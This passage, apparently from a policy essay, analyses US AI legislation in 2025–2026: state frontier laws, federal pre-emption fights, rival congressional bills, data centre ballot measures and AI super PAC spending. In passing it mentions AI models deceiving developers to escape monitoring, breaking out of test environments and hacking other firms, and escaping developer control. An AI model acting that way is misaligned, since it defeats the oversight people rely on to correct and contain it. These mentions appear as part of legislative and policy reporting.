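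The Illinois House approved the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). anintent, citing NBC News, reports a Senate vote of 52–5. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the bill on 6 July, argued that Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). His argument appeals to distrust of corporate power, but we can't tell from a unanimous vote which arguments persuaded legislators.

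Industry support was stronger than it had been in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and harm to open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. The two companies already faced similar disclosure duties in California and would soon face them in New York, so much of SB 315 would add little to their obligations, although the audit requirement was new. The legislature voted before the July hack of Hugging Face, so the hack cannot explain the result.

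The Illinois law suggests that frontier bills can pass without lawmakers continually removing duties. After two states had passed light laws, Illinois was able to add further duties with the largest developers' agreement. In New York, however, the governor had used the text of California's law to weaken a stronger bill.

### Do everyday rules build machinery for frontier rules?

Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that laws passed after chatbot scandals would also help reduce catastrophic risk. If frontier laws come about this way, they should reuse the offices and procedures created for everyday harms. The laws in these three states show little sign of such reuse.

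| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Companies offering companion chatbots |
| Reports | Incidents, within 15 days | Incidents, within 72 hours | Incidents, within 72 hours | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Office of Suicide Prevention |
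| Independent audit | Removed before passage | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Removed before passage |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lawsuits by injured people |

A company that runs a companion chatbot on its own frontier model may have to comply with both California laws, which have separate reporting channels. If the chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, that is a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if it also meets the law's tests, such as a loss of control that causes death. If the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe, the company must report this to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Office of Suicide Prevention has no role.

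SB 53's whistleblower protection is just as specific. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects disclosures about catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53. An engineer who reports that a chatbot is flirting with children would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

The order of events doesn't support the claim in California either, because Newsom signed the frontier law first. New York did start with an everyday law: Lima-Strong reports that in May 2025 Hochul signed a measure requiring companion chatbots to respond to users who mention suicide. But the text of New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, came from California's SB 53, and the office that enforces it is in a department that regulates finance. Illinois lawmakers likewise modelled SB 315 on the frontier laws of California and New York.

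Organisations did carry over from the everyday campaigns. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California worked on both chatbots and frontier AI in the same session, against the same opponents, and parents recruited to campaign about social media later wrote to Hochul about catastrophic risk. This is a weaker form of the argument, since a campaign group can rally its members behind a frontier bill even if no earlier law has passed.

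Frontier and everyday AI laws could still come to share an office or auditors, though in either case the frontier law would be helping the everyday one. New York's office could take on chatbots if the legislature widened its powers, and firms that learn to audit frontier developers in Illinois could sell audits of companion apps.

So far, the chatbot laws have led to more legislation on chatbots. In 2026, a California bill proposed to change when SB 243's duties apply, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In May, the Assembly passed AB 2023, which would require a crisis response when a child signals self-harm and restrict manipulative design (Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026)).

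## The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can block state frontier AI laws through pre-emption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state law. In May 2025, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law, the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

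The fight over federal pre-emption is the strongest evidence that people with different complaints about AI can win something together. The White House and members of Congress later proposed narrower forms of pre-emption that spared state laws on children and data centres but could still override duties on developers of advanced models.

### Who opposed the ten-year ban

The ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also pushed for it. Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* reports that some technology leaders wanted a single federal law instead of a patchwork of state rules. But the ban included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

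The Senate's version would have denied states that enforced their own AI rules access to a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation*. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force because the provision failed.

Opponents of the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI enforcement included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition of 77 organisations against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year moratorium "too blunt" and wanted Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they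 test them (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

Amodei's concern was close to the purpose of frontier regulation, but the senators who led the opposition raised other concerns. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said states should be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes and pass laws on self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). The few Republicans who broke with their party argued that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

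The most important of these Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, first objected that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She then agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, a leading supporter of pre-emption, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. She later abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring the amendment that removed the ban.

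Under the original text, Blackburn's state of Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Nashville's music industry probably explains the exemption for artists. Cantwell argued that the compromise failed to address Blackburn's own concerns, saying that it "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and would shield AI and social media companies from lawsuits and state rules (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

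The compromise was an early attempt to make concessions on other AI issues without conceding on frontier regulation. If Blackburn had kept supporting it and the Senate had agreed, child-safety laws and artists' protections would have survived, but states would have faced the same penalty for enforcing frontier AI laws until 2030.

The 99 to 1 vote overstates how many senators opposed the ban on its merits. Only Thom Tillis voted against removing it, so Cruz must have voted to remove the provision he had just been negotiating to save. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters had little reason to publicly back a provision that was going to fail. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. The outcome probably depended on those few votes, and Blackburn gave child safety as the main reason for hers.

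### What voters said about the ban

Common Sense Media and the polling company Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters shortly before the Senate vote. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. Seventy percent said Congress should not prohibit states from enacting or enforcing AI and technology regulation "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens from online dangers".

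| Position, as the press release words it | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the ten-year provision in the budget bill | 59% | 50% |
| Congress should not prohibit state regulation, because of the risk to children's protections | 70% | 68% |

The increase was 11 points among all voters and 18 among Republicans, which suggests that the child safety argument was especially effective with voters from the party that controlled the Senate. But it may not have converted any supporters of the ban. In response to the first question, 31% of Republicans supported the ban and 19% took neither side, so the whole 18-point increase could have come from that 19%.

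The mention of children may not account for the whole increase, because the two questions also differed in other ways. The second left out the ten-year period and the budget bill, and it covered technology regulation in general. It also gave a reason for one answer but no argument for a national standard.

Other results point the same way but have similar faults. In the poll, 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". On a more neutral question, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Many people who want federal rules evidently want state rules too, which helps to explain why the Chamber of Commerce could find a preference for federal action on AI safety in its 2024 poll on SB 1047.

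None of the published results concerns catastrophic risk or frontier models. A parent could have opposed the ban because of sexualised images, with no opinion on whether developers should test for biological weapons, and still have been defending California's power to require such tests.

### Why a general ban unites its opponents

Advocates of a frontier bill usually have to persuade parents, performers or trade unionists to work for a law that does little about their own complaints. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws removed this difficulty because it covered both frontier laws and the laws these groups cared about. A group that called its senator to save a deepfake law was also protecting future frontier laws, even if none of its members had heard of frontier regulation.

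Everyday distrust can help frontier regulation in this way even if it doesn't change how people view frontier AI. The help made a practical difference, because three states enacted frontier laws within about a year of the vote. But it depended on how broadly Congress had written the ban, and supporters of pre-emption could write the next one differently.

Suppose 30 senators care mainly about protecting child-safety laws, 12 about local control of data centres and 10 about frontier AI laws. A general ban on state AI laws would face 52 opponents and fail. If its sponsors exempted laws on children and data centres, and this satisfied the first two groups, only 10 opponents would remain.

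### The order of December 2025

The White House tried again in November, when it circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the new push, citing the states' role in protecting consumers (IAPP, *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said Trump needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the "pro-family and child-safety movement" (Weigel 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

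Trump signed the order on 11 December. It set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and required the Commerce Department to publish by March 2026 a list of state laws it considered onerous. It also used conditions on federal funding to pressure states. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) advised clients that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted.

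The signed version contained exemptions that the draft lacked. The president's advisers were to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws, but they could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state measures on child safety, on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* quotes this list, which also leaves room for other topics.

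The list did not include duties on frontier developers. ZwillGen expected the Commerce Department's targets to include rules on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. California's SB 53 is largely a transparency law, and Trump's advisers could not easily classify it as a child-safety law.

These exemptions look like separate concessions, because they appeared after a month of complaints and matched two of the most popular ones. DLA Piper (2025) suggested that the references to children might be a response to bipartisan concern about chatbots, and linked the protection of communities to bipartisan interest in local control over data centres. The firm inferred the White House's motives from the text, but the change between the two drafts supports its reading.

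The concession was smaller than it may have sounded. According to Arroyo's summary for Lawfare, a legal affairs website, the exemptions are in the order's section on legislative proposals and restrict what the advisers may recommend to Congress. By that description, they do not rule out a Justice Department lawsuit over a child-safety law.

The White House's recommendations to Congress followed in March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a federal framework, apparently this one, that kept a similar division. States could still enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, and decide where companies put AI infrastructure. The framework favoured existing regulators over a new federal AI agency. A state requirement to test frontier models does not fit easily into any of the areas the framework reserved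 for the states.

### From a broad draft to a narrow override

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the main duties in state frontier laws national, including published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

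Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. It would have overridden California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, a protection that voice actors had wanted in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, opposed the draft in its existing form but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. It also noted that Obernolte had moved a long way from his support for the 2025 ban.

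Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duties:

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an independent audit every year.
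- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risk.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend its development, release or internal use. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

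The bill's pre-emption clause would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted. Unlike a general ban on state AI laws, it would have let states keep their laws protecting minors, their rules on how people and businesses use AI, and their general laws.

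A parents' group could therefore have ignored the clause without losing anything it had campaigned for on chatbots. Supporters of frontier regulation also had a reason to accept the clause, because the federal duties were in several ways stronger than the state ones. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Other supporters praised its light touch on smaller companies or cited the hack of Hugging Face that month. None of the ten supporters quoted in the release mentioned children, jobs or deepfakes.

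Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, preferred uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the outside assessors meant to replace them would take years to establish. The override also had no end date. ARI also worried that loose drafting might let companies use the clause against laws protecting patients and consumers, which would give groups with everyday concerns a reason to oppose it despite the exemptions.

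### Did the exemptions split the coalition?

The closest evidence that exemptions can win over critics of pre-emption comes from the consumer group Public Knowledge. The group opposed the June draft because its pre-emption went too far, but backed the July bill after the sponsors protected state authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). This account comes from a sponsor's office, which had an interest in presenting the narrower clause as a success. Public Knowledge also backed the bill because, it said, frontier models needed binding rules at every stage from development to use.

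Two months later, on 16 September, Public Knowledge asked for more in a letter to the Senate that 19 other organisations also signed, published by ARI (2026). The other signatories included Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as AI safety groups such as Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

The letter asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. It called the risks from advanced AI catastrophic and "plausibly existential". It cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and argued that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endangered users. The letter said that extra rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not include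 them in the minimum it demanded.

Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter mainly about frontier AI, though they could have concentrated on children's chatbots. The July bill would have left state laws protecting minors in place, and the December order had told the president's advisers not to propose overriding child-safety laws. Their signatures are good evidence that these separate concessions had not satisfied the child-safety organisations.

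However, nine months had passed since the order, and the Hugging Face hack and other incidents had changed the debate. The groups may have signed because those events alarmed them, or because they did not trust the exemptions to hold. Signing a letter also takes much less effort than running a lobbying campaign, and reflects the views of an organisation's leaders more than those of its members. No trade union or performers' organisation signed, so the letter included only part of the SB 1047 coalition.

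Meanwhile, Congress was considering children's chatbots separately. In June 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, introduced a bill to require safer design and parental controls (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Schiff later wrote one of the main frontier bills, so at least for him, working on children's chatbots did not get in the way of working on frontier AI.

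### The bills of late 2026

Anthropic offered Congress another version of the bargain in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, says the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

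Members of Congress then put forward bills that would regulate frontier AI without overriding stronger state laws. By 4 December there were three serious proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
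|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before every release of an advanced model | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |
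| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn an existing practice into law by requiring developers to get government approval before launching a model widely. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, and the Trump administration approved a wider launch in July.

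Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Besides putting evaluators inside companies, it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The government could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

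The bill's sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other firms. Beyer also cited recent incidents, along with warnings from experts. Maloy emphasised clear rules, outside checks, and room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", which was the arrangement the September letter had requested.

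None of the three mentioned chatbots, jobs or data centres. Their case rested on distrust of companies regulating themselves and on incidents involving advanced systems. If everyday grievances helped produce the bill, they did so indirectly, for example by making it harder to propose pre-emption.

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of pre-emption a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The coalition may deserve some credit, since it had defeated the 2025 ban and asked for exactly this change in September. But the summer's incidents would also have made it less attractive to trade state rules for weak federal ones.

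Dropping pre-emption may lose the bills support. Obernolte, who had long wanted to override state AI laws, was no longer a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act after Trahan revised it, although she said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills. A single national standard is one of the few things in frontier legislation that can appeal to companies and legislators who would otherwise oppose it, and these bills no longer include one.

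## Data centre opposition and the 2026 elections

While Congress argued over frontier AI bills in 2026, towns across the United States voted on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, seemingly mostly because of concerns about water, power bills and land. Some candidates who supported frontier AI regulation also won that day, but there is little evidence that voters chose them for that reason.

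### Why towns oppose data centres

On 23 September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to object to a billion-dollar data centre, reportedly for Meta. The township has about 8,000 residents, and the commission's meetings usually drew an audience of about three. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that more than a hundred people spoke against the data centre, that almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and that the meeting went on past 2 a.m. The township later paused data centre development for six months, and the developer withdrew the project.

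Nationally, water is also the reason most often cited in press reports for local opposition, according to an analysis by Heatmap, an energy news site. Electricity is another common complaint, because data centres use a great deal of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of new infrastructure on to all their customers. Residents also object to noise from cooling systems and generators, and to the amount of land the buildings take up.

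By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Heatmap found that in 2025 developers cancelled more than 25 projects, together worth more than $50 billion, after local opposition. Developers cancelled 40% of the projects that residents opposed. Some of those would probably have failed anyway for lack of power or money, in which case opposition stopped fewer than 40%.

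The opponents come from both parties. An organiser in Howell described a crowd that ranged from goths to "grandmas with walkers". Some opponents have since run for office. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) describes a man who told his local commissioners "We will primary you" when they approved a data centre near his home. In March he unseated a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary.

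Much of this opposition seems to be about living near a data centre rather than about AI. Understanding AI cites a Wired report that many factories that make servers and electrical parts for data centres face almost no opposition. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would have about as much reason to oppose the factories as the data centres. But a factory usually offers more permanent jobs than a data centre, so even people who dislike AI might welcome one.

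### The measures of November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). More than half were in Ohio. The table shows some of the results from Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
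| Ohio | 21 | Outright bans in Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana; bans on data centres using more than 25 megawatts in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury |
| Illinois | 7 | Support for moratoriums and restrictions, or rejection of proposals in favour of data centres |
| Nevada | 1 | Rejection of a plan to allow data centres on a particular site |
| Wisconsin | 1 | A requirement for voter approval of any development costing more than $450 million |
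| North Dakota | 1 | Rejection, in Harwood, of extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres |

Harwood was the only town where the side favouring data centres won. Elsewhere, opponents often won by large margins. The co-founder of Conserve Ohio, which supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, said several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In a separate vote in Monterey Park, California, 88% supported a permanent ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

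The 40 wins out of 41 exaggerate how united the country is, because a town whose residents are happy with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote. Also, some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. But the Ohio towns may not have been very unusual, since 71% of Ohioans in an October poll by Bowling Green State University favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

None of the main accounts of the results gives catastrophic risk as a reason for the votes. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. An organiser in Texas told Ruddock that rural voters resented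 politicians who closed their schools while giving billions to data centres.

Catastrophic risk did come up in some local campaigns. Understanding AI reports that activists who oppose data centres sometimes mention worries about AI's long-term direction. A few voters in Granville may have wanted to stop superintelligence, but their ballots look the same as those of neighbours who were worried about their wells. Counting them would require an exit poll that asked voters for their reasons.

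The measures are not frontier AI regulation, whatever the voters' reasons. A ban in Granville does not require a developer to test its models, and the developer can train the same models in another town.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to use local opposition to data centres to win national AI legislation. On 25 March 2026 they announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress had passed comprehensive AI legislation.

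The text, published as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks. Companies could not start, continue or upgrade such a site until new laws had met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

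- The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release, checking that they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers would have to benefit from AI, through policies that prevented job losses and shared the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres could not raise people's electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the communities they affected would have the power to reject them.

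The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This would make it harder for companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad.

Only the first set of conditions resembles frontier AI regulation, and it goes much further than SB 1047. It applies to all AI products, so even a chatbot that looks up train times would seem to need federal approval. SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models and did not require developers to get government permission before releasing them.

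The bill combines several conditions in an attempt to stop politicians from granting some demands and rejecting others. In California, protections for performers and rules on catastrophic risk were in separate bills, so Newsom could sign the first and veto the second. Under the Sanders bill, Congress could not restart construction just by promising to keep electricity bills down, because the safety and labour conditions would still be unmet.

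In practice the link is weaker than it looks, because residents who oppose data centres would get what they wanted as soon as the moratorium began and would have no reason to campaign for the safety laws that would allow construction to restart. The pressure to pass those laws would have to come from technology companies, which would want to build. But they could lobby to repeal the moratorium instead, and a later Congress could repeal it after dealing only with electricity bills.

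The bill also cites many kinds of worry. It lists ten warnings or plans from technology leaders and other prominent people. Six are at least partly about jobs, and one is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity. None mentions water, the most common local complaint. A second list cites calls to slow AI development, including the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause training for six months.

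The two sponsors emphasised different harms. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Ocasio-Cortez also spoke of "existential harm" to society, but her examples were surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills.

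Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers to "long-term economic and social stability" in its summary of the bill's safety conditions, where Sanders's office had written "the future of humanity". This may be only a change of presentation, but it suggests that some supporters found the bill easier to defend as protection against economic harm than against extinction.

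According to an Associated Press report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Sanders complained that Democratic leaders were not taking the issue seriously enough. Republican senator Josh Hawley said the bill was getting at "the real concern people have", a sympathetic comment but not an endorsement.

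In early December, journalists at Transformer left the moratorium out of their list of serious federal proposals on frontier AI. They did include government approval before release, but as part of Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which was not about data centres.

### Disagreements among the opponents of AI

A coalition of the kind Sanders wanted would include people who think one another's main complaint is mistaken. Some AI safety advocates believe that opponents of data centres greatly exaggerate the water problem. Understanding AI agrees, because data centres use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, though even a small share of the nation's water could strain one town's supply. Safety advocates who join a campaign about water may have to repeat a claim they think is false, or stay silent while their allies make it. The complaint about electricity is easier to share because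 data centres use large amounts of it.

Some people on the left have a similar objection to talk of extinction. They think AI companies exaggerate how fast the technology is improving, and they see warnings about superintelligence as part of the hype. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, could say clearly what AI policy it wanted.

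Some people who fear that AI could destroy humanity are also uncomfortable with their allies. Pause AI and Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group, jointly organised the London march of February 2026. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he believes AI could destroy humanity, complained that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that they expressed a general hostility to big technology companies, which he did not share.

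Another problem is that blocked projects can move elsewhere. After opponents defeated a data centre in Matthews, North Carolina, its developer proposed a similar one a hundred miles north in Stokes County. Signs against a data centre soon appeared there too, according to OPB. Companies can also build abroad, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

If the data centre goes to Stokes County instead of Matthews, Matthews residents still avoid the noise and construction. But for someone worried about catastrophic risk, the move changes almost nothing. Local campaigns would reduce that risk only if they blocked enough sites to limit companies' total computing power, or if campaigners went on to demand wider rules. Understanding AI warns that campaigners may lose interest after a local victory.

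### How much voters cared about AI

Before the elections, polls suggested that AI worried many people but would decide few votes. More than 75% of people in a September CNN poll had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), but AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's survey (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

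Data centres may have influenced more votes than such rankings imply. The cost of living was among voters' main concerns, and a person who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill can list that as a worry about prices. A fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon isn't tied to a leading issue in this way, so low rankings for AI probably reflect the number of people who vote on catastrophic risk more accurately than the number who vote on data centres.

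### Political committees and their advertisements

AI became a large source of campaign money even though it was a minor issue for most voters. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates.

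Two rival networks of these committees dominated. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network itself (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

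The networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that both support some guardrails and that their positions overlap on protecting children online. A donation to Public First is therefore not necessarily a donation in support of SB 1047, and a candidate backed by Leading the Future does not necessarily oppose all AI law.

Most voters could not have learned about these differences from the networks' advertising. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races but largely avoided mentioning AI in their television and digital ads. For example, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the ad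 did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to investing in technology to "defeat China".

An early advertisement against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was an exception because it attacked a frontier AI law directly. It claimed that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its argument was about business, and it did not dispute the danger of a catastrophe.

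Two smaller groups did try to make AI an election issue. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, attacked Republicans and Democrats in four states over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran advertisements in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania about Republicans' record on AI. Their results would be a better test of whether AI wins votes than those of the two large networks, although these races also differed in many other ways.

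The large networks also avoided most of the close contests. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

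### Foushee, Bores and Wiener

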